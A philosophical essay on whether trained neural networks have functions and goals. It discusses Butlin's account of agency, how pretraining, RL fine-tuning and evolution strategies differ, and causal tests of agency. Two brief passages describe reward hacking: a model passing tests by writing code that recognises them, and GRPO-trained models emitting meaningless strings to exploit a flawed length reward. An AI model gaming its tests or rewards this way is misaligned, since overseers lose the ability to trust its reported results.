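AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it receives an image and gives each category a probability, and the training program uses the correct label to adjust the weights. After enough images, some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the network to give "panda" a high probability. Training kept that causal link because the pattern correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions, but Butlin thinks it only performs a function, as a heart does, and pursues no goal.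 He concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak.

His contrasting example is DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. It sees the pixels on the screen, chooses a joystick movement or a button press, and receives the change in the score as its reward. Nobody tells it which move was right. It keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total future reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each move, it shifts that estimate in the direction of the error

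$$R + \gamma\,Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here *R* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the action that looks best there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose opening a door scores nothing but leads to treasure worth 100 points, while taking a coin on the near side of the door scores 5 and ends the game. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9 and, for simplicity, each update corrects the whole error. The first time the program takes the treasure, its estimate for that action rises to 100. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 100 − 0 = 90. The update passes credit for the treasure back to opening the door, which earned nothing itself but now has a higher estimate than taking the coin.

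Butlin calls behaviour instrumental if a system produces it because it contributes to good performance over a whole episode of interaction. AlexNet can't learn to behave in this way. Its answer to one image doesn't affect which image comes next, and its learning method would take no account of the effect if it did. On what Butlin calls the instrumental view, something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

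- At least some of its outputs depend on its inputs, and they do so because of a process that includes learning.
- That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs lead to new inputs influences it, and it functions to promote some form of feedback over episodes of interaction.

Butlin thinks a system can be an agent without representing where its actions lead, as long as where they lead affects what it learns. In a method called Monte Carlo control, for example, a program plays many complete episodes, records the total reward that followed each action in each situation, and then favours the actions with the best averages. It never predicts the next situation, but the situations its actions lead to affect the totals it learns from.

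A robot with a built-in program for running through one particular maze fails the test because it learned nothing. A planner that works out the best policy from a model its programmer supplied also fails. Butlin also excludes most systems that solve "multi-armed bandit" problems, in which a system chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards and has to find out which is best. These systems learn from reward, but their choices don't change the situation they face next.

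A system might therefore be on the second rung of the ladder, learning by trial and error, without having goals in Butlin's sense. A rat that tries two levers and comes to prefer the one that delivers more food is learning by trial and error, but it faces a bandit problem, in which its choice doesn't affect the options it has later. The rat is presumably still an agent in Butlin's sense, because it can also learn routes, where each turn affects where it can go next.

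### Functions of parts and goals of whole systems

A function explains why a part or property of a system is there. A goal explains why the whole system produced one output rather than another, by citing how such outputs tend to raise reward over an episode. The part of DQN that detects a door may have the function of detecting doors, but it doesn't have a goal, because only the whole system plays through episodes of the game.

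Having a goal in this modest sense doesn't require having a goal in mind, and it doesn't match the distinction psychologists draw between goal-directed action and habit. Butlin also says that his proposal still needs testing on living things. The proposal would gain support if most animals turned out to be agents while most plants, populations and organs did not.

Engineers sometimes stop the learning once a program plays well enough and then run it with a fixed policy. Butlin considers two ways of deciding whether such a program is still an agent. On the first, an agent is something that can learn to produce outputs for their instrumental value, so an untrained program is already an agent and a frozen one no longer is. On the second, an agent is something that performs actions, which are outputs with the right kind of causal history. A program then becomes an agent gradually, as learning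 comes to explain more of what it does, and remains one after the learning stops. Butlin finds the first view somewhat attractive but prefers the second, though one causal test of agency gives the opposite result.

His first reason is that if actions depend on history, then history can also supply the standard by which they succeed or fail, as it does for hearts. His second is that agents interest us because they act, so it makes sense to define action first. By this reasoning, the rat that learned a maze and then lost its ability to learn is still acting when it runs to the food. If someone moves the food, the rat fails by the standard set by its own past, even though it will never correct the mistake.

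Butlin argues against looking for agency in what happens just before an output, such as reasoning about what to do. He says this would make it hard to tell AlexNet and DQN apart, since neither does much reasoning at that point, yet he thinks they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

Butlin's account is less clear about where the boundary of the system lies. He says that a system with goals stores information about how its inputs relate to later feedback and uses it to modify itself. When developers train a language model, a separate program does much of this storing and modifying. If the agent was the network together with that program, developers release only part of the agent, and by Butlin's distinction a part has functions rather than goals. If the agent was the network alone, its goals can survive separation from the program. His general pattern of selection and learning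 favours the network, because the entity in that pattern is whatever has the features that feedback preserves. But he doesn't address the question directly, and whether a deployed model's purposes are its own depends heavily on the answer.

### One score or many choices

Butlin denies that GPT-3 and similar models are agents after pretraining alone. In training, their outputs don't affect their inputs, so they can't learn to produce one word for the sake of later ones. In his view, people later using them to write long texts, with each word added to the input for the next, doesn't make them agents. Butlin mentions that OpenAI fine-tuned one version, InstructGPT, by reinforcement learning, but he doesn't say whether it is an agent. He says that to be an agent, a language system would need training in which its outputs affected its later inputs, and some way of evaluating sequences of outputs.

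Reinforcement fine-tuning seems to provide both, but this may depend on what counts as an output. Suppose a model answers a prompt, gets one score for the whole answer and moves on to an unrelated prompt. If the output is the whole answer, this is a bandit problem in which the question varies, and nothing the model does affects what it sees next. If the output is a single token, each answer is an episode of perhaps a thousand choices, each of which changes the text the network sees next.

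The mathematics doesn't favour either description. The probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p_w(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p_w(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update is the gradient of this quantity multiplied by the score. One can calculate it once for the whole answer or token by token, giving every token the final score, and the weights change by exactly the same amount. (Some methods also estimate how promising an unfinished answer is, which only makes sense if the answer is an episode.)

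Some translation programs use beam search, which compares several possible sentences internally before committing to one. Butlin treats the whole sentence as the output and concludes that beam search doesn't make a program an agent. A chatbot that samples its answer is different, because each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next. If answers that begin by listing the possible cases tend to end correctly, training makes that opening more probable, although the opening receives no reward of its own. Monte Carlo control credits early moves in the same way, and Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control.

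The token description therefore fits his conditions better, but the environment is very simple. The next input is always the old text plus the new token, and nothing outside the model responds until the answer is complete. This training also doesn't reward an answer for what the user says next, so any goals it gives the model extend no further than the end of the answer.

Long tasks with tools remove most of this doubt. Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program. It can search files, edit them and run the code, and its score depends on whether the final version works. Searching the files earns no reward itself, but training makes it more probable because of what it lets the model find and then do. Searching plays the same role as DQN's door, and the model's next input now comes from a computer whose response depends on the command. On Butlin's view, a model trained this way produces such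 commands for their instrumental value, and continues to do so after developers release it with fixed weights. His view also allows for degrees. The model may have learned some of these commands in pretraining by imitating programmers, and to that extent they are not actions.

On this account, the goal is whatever the training rewarded. If the score came from a set of tests, a model that passes them by writing code to recognise the tests has succeeded by the standard of its training, even if the code is useless. Whether networks come to represent or pursue what their training rewarded is an empirical question. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes the stronger claim that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment are capable of something one may reasonably call action for reasons. This is close to the third rung, and claiming it for a language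 model would require evidence that the model searches ahead.

### What pretraining and human feedback contribute

A network's history may also determine what its internal states are about. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the states of a system that handles only text could refer to the world independently of human interpretation. They require a causal link to the world that carries information, and a history that gives the system a function involving the world. Text can supply the link, just as most people's thoughts about enriched uranium are connected to uranium only through what others have said. The function depends on how developers trained the model.

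In pretraining, the model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and whether it succeeds depends only on the text. In training from human feedback, raters told to prefer truthful answers mark down false ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this also gives the model the function of producing true statements. The model can have this function even if it performs it poorly, just as prey animals' alarm has the function of detecting predators even though they often react to predators that aren't there.

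More tentatively, they suggest that examples in a prompt can set a temporary standard of this kind, and that pretraining may do so in narrow areas such as board games, where predicting the next move well depends on the rules. But they argue that using a model for a task is not enough to set such a standard, and give the example of SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's actions don't give the model a function that involves apples.

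Williams reaches a similar conclusion, using an example in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but the news spreads slowly, so most people still write "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" is correct if its task is to predict likely text, but wrong if its task is to name the capital. Williams thinks the model's training history determines which task it has. Pretraining reinforces probable continuations even when they are false, whereas human feedback selects against false answers because they are false.

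This affects how researchers should score experiments. Williams discusses a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, who disturbed two models' internal representations of where cities are and found that the models then named the wrong country more often. Because the models had only been pretrained, Williams argues that the researchers should have measured whether the answers became less probable, rather than less true. He also suggests that researchers could adjust a model's internal geometry towards either the facts or patterns of wording, and see which adjustment helps more. For example, text may link Australia more closely to Sydney than to Canberra.

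Williams, and Coelho Mollo and Millière, probably claim too much for human feedback. Raters can only reward what they believe to be true. If they hadn't heard about Kraków either, they would prefer "Warsaw", and training would reinforce it. Williams says the frog hunts flies rather than black specks because only flies helped to keep the behaviour going. By the same reasoning, the function here is to win approval, because training reinforces false answers that raters like and not true ones that they dislike. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention as an initial reason for doubt that fine-tuning trains models to tell people what they want to hear. Winning approval is still a different function from predicting text. The case for a function that involves more than opinion is stronger where a program checks the answer by running code.

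Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that it would be odd if fine-tuning, a relatively marginal part of training, made the difference between a model having meaningful states and lacking them. People wonder whether models mean anything because the models perform so impressively, and that performance comes mostly from pretraining. GPT-3 improved on earlier fine-tuned models at a range of tasks without any fine-tuning of its own. Grindrod instead argues that a model's words can have meaning because they belong to an existing language, even if the model has no meaningful mental states.

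This objection is not very damaging for functions, because a short final stage can introduce a new standard without contributing much to overall performance. It is more troublesome for goals, because Butlin makes agency depend on how much of a system's behaviour the right kind of learning explains. If reinforcement fine-tuning only adjusted a chatbot's tone, the chatbot would hardly be an agent. Grindrod's examples are also from an earlier generation of models. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models have since become more capable and are more often part of systems that use tools.

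Functions can also change. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer started selling it as a toy and improving it as one, for example by adding colours. WD-40 is a product for driving water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but lubricating is not its function, because the makers don't seem to have altered it for that purpose. A fine-tuned language model resembles Play-Doh, because developers have optimised it to answer questions and give advice. It follows that using a chatbot as a therapist doesn't make it one unless developers train it for that role.

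The examples show that a later stage of development can change a thing's function, but they are a poor guide to whose purpose it is. Play-Doh is for playing with because of what its makers and buyers want, and the dough itself has no purposes. A network differs from dough in that feedback on its own behaviour shaped it, but accounts such as Shea's and Butlin's are needed to explain why that difference matters.

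Grzankowski and colleagues also compare the claim that a model is "just a next-token predictor" with the gene's-eye view of evolution, on which genes are the only units of selection. Critics of that view distinguish replicators, which get copied, from interactors, such as organisms, which deal with the environment and so affect which replicators spread. Explaining how genes assemble an organism leaves out much of what the organism does. Similarly, a model assembles its answer token by token, but that doesn't explain why one model knows about baseball and another about baking. The comparison works as a warning about levels of explanation but less well as an account of selection, because predicting a token doesn't make it spread. Someone who thinks models only predict tokens could also reply that the two models know different things because they learned from different texts.

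Goldstein and Levinstein defend pretraining more directly as a source of functions. They regard it as artificial selection of weights, in which a configuration's function depends on its role in reducing the loss. They acknowledge that mutations in evolution are random, whereas training moves the weights towards lower loss, but they don't think this difference matters, because both processes optimise something and so distinguish normal from abnormal performance. On Shea's account they are right, because learning from feedback is itself a source of functions. On a stricter theory that accepts only selection among variants, pretraining gives a network functions only if gradient steps count as such selection.

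They add that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. Some grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook, so pretraining could select for internal states that track physical facts. Williams accepts this possibility. Such states would have functions that involve the world, even though the model as a whole had only the task of predicting tokens. Pretraining could therefore give many parts of a network functions without giving the network a goal, which is also Butlin's view of pretrained models.

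### Copies, imitations and accidents

Animals don't pass on learned habits by duplicating their brains, so philosophers writing about function have rarely had to consider copies of a learner. But a company may copy a file of weights to a thousand servers. None of the running copies went through training, but they still have functions under the selected-effects theory. A heart has its function because of what earlier hearts did, and a copy likewise exists because of what earlier versions of its weights did. If one server's file becomes corrupted and its model writes nonsense, that copy is malfunctioning. Butlin says that by agents he means particular implementations rather than algorithms, which suggests that the copies would be a thousand agents with one shared history, each pursuing its goals in its own conversations.

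Distillation produces a less exact copy. Developers train a new network, the student, to predict the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Butlin discusses the general case of using supervised learning to imitate a reinforcement learner. He denies that the imitation is an agent, even if it behaves in exactly the same way. He admits that in a sense it acts for instrumental value, since this explains why the teacher behaved as it did. But the student's own learning only compared each output with the correct one, so describing it as acting for instrumental value is just an interpretation of what it learned to copy.

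This verdict is hard to reconcile with granting goals to copied files. Copying a file also doesn't depend on whether the behaviour is good, and the teacher's rewards help explain what both the copied file and the student do. Butlin could answer that a copied file preserves the mechanism that reward shaped, whereas training a student produces a new mechanism that matches only the teacher's behaviour. That difference is real, but it is not obvious why goals should depend on it.

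Some training methods mix supervised and reinforcement learning, which makes the two harder to separate. Developers can have a model attempt a problem many times, discard the failures and train the same model to predict its own successes. This has the form of supervised learning, but in the simplest case it makes the same update as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Butlin's conditions require that the results of a system's own behaviour affect what it learns, so this model could meet them, while a model that learned from another model's successes would not.

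A random number generator could, by chance, produce exactly the weights of a trained model. Philosophers discuss a similar case called the swampman, a perfect replica of a living person that emerges by chance from a swamp. Butlin accepts that such a replica would not immediately be an agent, and the same reasoning applies to the accidental network. It would write the same programs and pass the same tests as the trained model, but no learning would explain its behaviour, and its parts would have no functions. To predict what a network will do, one can therefore ignore this kind of history and look at the weights.

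A replica of a rat would not remain in this position for long, because it would start learning as soon as it moved, and its new habits would have functions and serve goals like any other rat's. The accidental network has fixed weights, so it would never become an agent by learning. If a company found it useful and kept using it for that reason, the network might acquire functions through the company's choices, but on Butlin's account it would still have no goals.

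## Mathematical comparison of gradient training with selection

According to the strictest selected-effects theory, training can give a network functions only if it selects among variants. Training would trivially count as selection in a loose sense of the word, because almost any process keeps some things and eliminates others.

*A general account of selection* (Hull, Langman and Glenn, 2001) offers a stricter definition, meant to be tested against biological evolution, the immune system and operant learning. It defines selection as repeated cycles of copying with variation, in which some variants leave more copies than others because of how they interact with their environment. When a virus enters the body, for example, the cells whose antibodies fit it multiply faster than the rest. A gravel sieve does not select in this sense, because the large stones it keeps have no descendants, and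 nobody would say that a stone is large in order to stay in the sieve.

Operant learning is a harder case because it is unclear what gets copied. A pigeon that gets food by pecking a button pecks it more often, and today's peck counts as a copy of yesterday's under a loose test. The test requires that the two pecks share some feature, that the earlier one helped to cause the later one, and that the later one would lack the feature if the earlier one had lacked it. The earlier peck affects the later one only by changing the pigeon's brain, but a mother's heart doesn't build her child's heart directly either, and hearts are the standard example of something with a selected function.

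Natural selection can't have favoured beliefs about protons, so the philosopher David Papineau proposed that learning selects them and thereby gives them functions. The objection is that only some learning works like this. Somebody who reads that a museum closes on Mondays acquires a belief without trying out any alternatives. Simon and Hessen, in *Selection as a Domain general Evolutionary Process*, defend learning as an evolutionary process, but by learning they mean how organisms generate and refine new behaviour. Someone who reads the museum's hours does neither, so this defence doesn't answer the objection.

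A philosopher who accepts the objection can still follow Ruth Millikan in saying that natural selection gave our belief-forming mechanisms their function, and that beliefs get their functions from those mechanisms. This would have the odd result that a language model's functions derive from its developers' purposes, because people designed the training algorithm. Shea and Butlin avoid this result by accepting feedback as a source of functions whether or not it involves selection.

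### How the training stages fit the definition

Choosing between versions fits Hull's definition of selection well when developers build a new version from an earlier one's weights, because test results then affect which versions have successors.

Pretraining is a poor fit for selection because each setting of the weights normally has only one successor. Treating every small step the weights might have taken as a variant, with gradient descent picking the best, doesn't solve this, because the steps not taken have no effects that could influence which one survives. The network's outputs don't fit either, because they don't form a lineage. A model learns to write "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is" because those words appear together in the training text, and it need not have written "Canberra" before.

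Reinforcement fine-tuning fits selection better if the variants are answers. Suppose the model solves a puzzle by drawing up a table and gets a high score. The update makes answers with tables more common, and a later answer with a table counts as a copy of the first under the loose test. This is like the pigeon's case, with the weights in place of the pigeon's brain.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a question with A 80% of the time and with B 20% of the time. B is correct and earns a reward of 1, while A earns 0. For simplicity, each answer is a single token, and training acts directly on the two scores, or logits, from which the network computes its probabilities. If the logits are *z*, the probability of answer *i* is

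$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the gap between the logits matters here. It starts at ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in favour of A.

In pretraining, the next token of the text is B. With a step size of 1, the update adds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to B's logit and subtracts 0.8 from A's. The gap between A's logit and B's becomes 1.39 − 1.6 = −0.21, so B is now more likely than A, with a probability of about 0.55. This happens whether or not the model has ever answered B.

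In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, the reward multiplies the change in the logits that makes the sampled answer more likely. If the model answers B, the logits change by the same amounts as in pretraining. If it answers A, the reward is zero and the logits stay the same. Averaged over many samples, B's logit rises by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and A's falls by the same amount, which raises the probability of B to about 0.26.

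A replicator step, which comes from the mathematics of evolution, treats the probabilities as shares of a population, multiplies each by *e* to the power of its reward, and rescales them to add up to 1. Before rescaling, A's share stays at 0.8 and B's becomes 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.54, so B ends at about 0.40.

The average policy-gradient step and the replicator step are closely related. Writing r̄ for the average reward, they change the logit of answer *i* by

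$$\Delta z_i^{\text{policy gradient}} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \Delta z_i^{\text{replicator}} = r_i - \bar r$$

Subtracting the average in the replicator step doesn't change the probabilities, because it shifts every logit by the same amount. The only difference between the two steps is the factor *p*, the answer's current probability. It matters little for common answers but a great deal for rare ones, as a second starting point shows.

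| Update | B starts at 0.2 | B starts at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining step towards B | 0.55 | 0.0073 |
| Replicator step | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Average policy-gradient step | 0.26 | 0.001002 |

In a replicator step, every variant, however rare, gets its reward. A sampled policy has to produce a rare answer before it can be rewarded for it, so a model that gives the right answer once in a thousand attempts will usually learn nothing from a single attempt.

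Practical methods subtract a baseline from the reward, which lowers the probability of poor answers as well as raising that of good ones. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. In a group of eight that contains both answers, GRPO lowers the probability of A and raises that of B. But if all eight are A, every score equals the average and nothing changes. When B has a probability of 0.2, about 17% of groups are all A, and when it has a probability of 0.001, more than 99% are.

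With a baseline fixed in advance, by contrast, an answer can gain probability without being tried. If the baseline is a reward of 0.2 and answer A earns less, A loses probability, which must go to B, the only other answer. With thousands of possible answers, the lost probability spreads over all the others, and those that were already likely gain most. A's failure therefore doesn't indicate which of them is right.

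Pretraining therefore supplies the answer, whereas reinforcement depends on the model producing it first. In a real network, answers share weights, so rewarding one can also make related answers more likely before the model has tried them. (Whether reinforcement adds new abilities in practice is a question for experiments.)

The example also separates two explanations of the same behaviour. After reinforcement, the model answers B because answering B earned a reward, whereas after pretraining it answers B because B was in the text, and the consequences of answering B played no part.

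### Gradient descent and random mutation

Gradient descent tries out no variants, but a procedure that does so can have nearly the same result. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a simple form of neuroevolution, the training of networks by random mutation. Their procedure has three steps:

- Add a small random number to every weight. The numbers are independent and have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ.
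- Measure how much the loss *U* has changed. If it has not risen, keep the mutation.
- If the loss has risen by Δ*U*, keep the mutation with probability *e* to the power of −βΔ*U*, and otherwise go back to the old weights. The number β sets how strict the test is.

For very small mutations, the weights *x* then change over time as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U(x) + \text{noise}$$

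The first term is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. To see why, suppose the network has a single weight and the loss rises as that weight increases. Mutations that lower the weight are always accepted, but some that raise it are rejected, so the weight falls on average. When the slope is steeper, more of the increases are rejected and the weight falls faster. Under the strictest test, which rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the weights still drift downhill, but their speed no longer depends on the steepness.

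Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training small networks to reproduce a sine wave. The larger one had eight hidden layers and 7,489 adjustable parameters. Individual runs varied widely, but averaging 100 runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. Their formulas explain this variation. Under the strictest test, the random part of a typical step in this network is about 150 times as long as the useful part, so the drift becomes visible only over many steps or runs.

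The proof assumes that the weights alone determine the loss and that mutations are small. With larger mutations, the network may still learn, but along a different path, and with very large ones it does not learn in any reasonable time.

The procedure needs no population. A mutant either replaces its parent or disappears, so the closest thing to competition is between two versions of one network. This is clearly generate-and-test, but a borderline case of selection on Hull and colleagues' definition. Gradient descent isn't necessarily generate-and-test as well. A person can reach the bottom of a field by taking random steps and undoing most of the uphill ones, or by checking the slope with a spirit level and walking down. Both routes may be the same on average, but only the first involves trying steps and seeing how they turn out.

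### What the Price equation can establish

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank draws a much wider connection. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from a formula that biologists use to describe evolutionary change. If variants have trait values θ and relative fitnesses *w*, the average trait changes by

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

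The first term is the change that occurs because variants with some trait values become more common, and the second is the change in the values themselves. From this, Frank derives a general form for updates:

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol\xi$$

The force **f** is the slope of performance with respect to the traits or weights. The metric **M** stretches or shrinks movement in different directions. The bias **b** includes momentum, the tendency to continue in the direction of earlier steps. The term ξ is noise. Gradient descent on random batches of data uses mainly force and noise, and the optimizer Adam adds momentum and a metric that adapts during training. Bayesian updating also fits this form, with the likelihood of the evidence in the role of fitness.

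This framework is a good way to compare algorithms. In the A/B example, for instance, the policy-gradient and replicator steps have the same force but different metrics. But the framework can't establish that an algorithm is selection. Frank describes his law as a notational partition of change, "not an empirical hypothesis". Relative fitness in the Price equation is a variant's new share divided by its old one. In the pretraining step above, B's share rises from 0.2 to 0.55, so its relative fitness is about 2.8. The equation then describes the whole change as selection for B, even if the model has never produced B or been affected by the results of doing so.

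The derivation also leaves aside a relevant difference between natural selection and gradient descent. In natural selection, the metric is the variation present in the population. A population of identical animals has none, so selection can't change it, however advantageous a new trait would be. To reach gradient descent, Frank lets the population shrink towards a single point, where the slope becomes a gradient and the metric has to come from somewhere else, such as the programmer's choice. Gradient descent can therefore change a single network without any variation. The two processes do share a mathematical form, but anyone who thinks that functions require a history of competition among variants will find the missing variation more important.

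### Evolution strategies for language models

Researchers can also replace gradients with a population. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned every weight of language models in this way, which many had thought impractical for networks with billions of weights. In each round, their program makes 30 variants of the model by adding random noise ε to all the weights. Each variant answers the training questions and gets a score. The program then moves the original weights θ by an average of the noise, in which each variant's noise counts in proportion to its score:

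$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here *N* is the number of variants, α sets the step size, and *Z* is a variant's score relative to the others, positive if above average and negative if below. Each variant always picks its most probable next token, so all the variation comes from the weights, not from sampling answers.

This method is closer to natural selection than gradient descent is, because whole networks vary, act and contribute unequally to the next generation. Unlike in biology, a variant that did badly contributes its noise in reverse, as if an unfit animal passed on the opposites of its traits.

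Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, against about 21 for the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The smallest model started at 0.1% and reached 14.4% with evolution strategies, but at most 0.5% with reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can't find good answers to reward if a weak model hardly ever produces any, whereas changing the weights may create a variant that does. In the A/B example, sampling may never produce B, but some altered network might have B as its most likely answer.

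The size of this advantage is doubtful. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the same implementation of evolution strategies with a different implementation of GRPO and found that the two scored within three or four points of each other. They suggest that differences in implementation, settings or scoring may explain the disagreement. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, also found a small gap on Countdown, where a model with 4 billion weights rose from 20.5% to 75.1% with 100 rounds of evolution strategies and to 74.5% with GRPO. Evolution strategies clearly work on large networks, but the evidence that they do much better than reinforcement learning comes from one set of experiments.

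### Similar scores from different networks

Hoy and colleagues then compared the networks themselves. They trained the same model in turn on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no questions about short texts. After Countdown, evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO had, and in an almost unrelated direction.

Most of this movement was a random walk. Very few directions in the space of weights affect any given task, and in all the others the scores carry no information, so the noise simply accumulates. Hoy and colleagues show that in *d* such directions, the expected squared distance after *T* rounds is

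$$\mathrm{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

For Hoy and colleagues' step size of 0.00075, 100 rounds, 30 variants and about 4 billion weights, the formula gives a distance of 87, which is what they measured. After all four tasks, or 400 rounds, it gives 173, and they measured 173.0. The networks trained by the two methods are still closely related. When Hoy and colleagues mixed the two sets of weights in various proportions, accuracy didn't collapse for any mixture.

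But the extra movement has side effects. After the four tasks, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, its score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Training for 300 rounds per task instead of 100 gave the best results on single tasks, but when the model learned the tasks in sequence, the longer training made it noticeably worse at the earlier ones.

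The methods may also differ in how they lead models to exploit a flawed reward. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one, without checking whether they were right. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless they were penalised strongly enough for departing from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies didn't do so in any of the reported runs, even without a penalty. The proposed explanation is that evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of slightly different networks, and a trick that works for one network may fail for its neighbours. This is reasonable, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test it directly, and a single task with four runs per setting is little evidence for a general difference.

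### Whether purposes could depend on the algorithm

The choice of algorithm can affect what a network does, so it may affect which aims, if any, the network acquires. It is harder to say whether the choice would matter if different algorithms produced the same network.

A strict selected-effects theory holds that functions require competing variants, so it implies that a network trained by evolution strategies could have functions that an identical network trained by gradient descent lacked. Evolution strategies save memory because they need no backpropagation, so a company could give its model functions just by switching methods to cut costs. That is hard to believe when both methods reward the same answers. The feedback accounts handle the case better, since on those accounts both networks' behaviour results from the same rewards.

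The A/B example is harder for the feedback accounts. The pretraining step and the policy-gradient step after a sampled B produce exactly the same logits. Two models could therefore match even though one copied B from a text and the other tried it and earned a reward. On Butlin's account, neither has a goal, because choosing a single answer doesn't affect what the model sees next. But the two would have different functions, one to match the text and the other to earn the reward. This seems acceptable, because the functions describe what each model's training preserved, and the two trainings preserved B for different reasons.

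Where fine-tuning falls on the ladder may also depend on the algorithm. GRPO changes the same network that gave the answers, much as a rat in a maze learns from its own attempts. In evolution strategies, variants of a central network answer the training questions, and the program discards them after recording their scores. The central network's weights carry over, but it never answers a training question itself. If a rung is a process, switching from GRPO to evolution strategies moves fine-tuning down from trial-and-error learning towards natural selection. If a rung is a capacity of the finished network, the switch matters only if it produces different weights.

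The boundary is less clear in practice, because Qiu and colleagues' program makes each variant by adding noise to a single copy of the model in place, then removing it. This could be described as 30 short-lived siblings or as one network that tries out 30 changes to itself. Either way, no test of the deployed network alone could reveal which method produced a given set of weights. That would require examining the training, for example by changing the rewards and training again.

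## Causal tests of whether the agent is the network or its training process

Changing the rewards and retraining is one form of a more general experiment, in which the experimenter changes the effects of a system's actions and sees whether the system then acts differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this experiment to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

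A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't be bigger if the pipe were wider.

### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse heads left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability *p* = 0.75 it reaches the square it was heading for, and otherwise it slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. A mouse that heads right can get the cheese by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

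$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

Heading left gives 0.30, so the mouse should head right. If the experimenter lowers *q* to 0.1, the two figures swap and the mouse should head left. They also swap if *q* stays the same but the ice becomes so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25, because the mouse then usually ends up on the side it was trying to avoid.

The mouse can respond only to changes it can find out about. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse in the same squares many times and keeping the change in place throughout, so that it can learn from earlier trials. If the cheese were instead moved in a single trial, after the mouse had settled into a habit, the mouse couldn't know about the change, so its failure to respond would not count against its being an agent.

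To record the results, Kenton and colleagues extend an ordinary causal diagram, in which the mouse's choice affects its position and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. They give each variable a second node for its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the position is the slipperiness *p*, the mechanism of the outcome is the cheese probability *q*, and the mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule. If changing *q* changes the decision rule, they draw an arrow from *q* to the decision rule. This arrow is a precise version of the everyday claim that the mouse goes right because of the cheese. The rock has no such arrow, since its size doesn't respond to the pipe.

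Further interventions separate the mouse's goal from its means. Suppose the cheese appears at random, regardless of where the mouse is. The ice then no longer matters and the decision rule stops responding to *p*, so the mouse was adjusting to the ice only to get the cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the rule also stops responding to the cheese probability, which shows that the mouse was responding to it because of what its choice could bring about.

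Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly under five assumptions. One is that every agent finds its best policy after any change, which real mice and networks often fail to do. Under weaker assumptions the procedure can still find decisions, but it may also report some that don't exist.

### Thermostats and frozen networks

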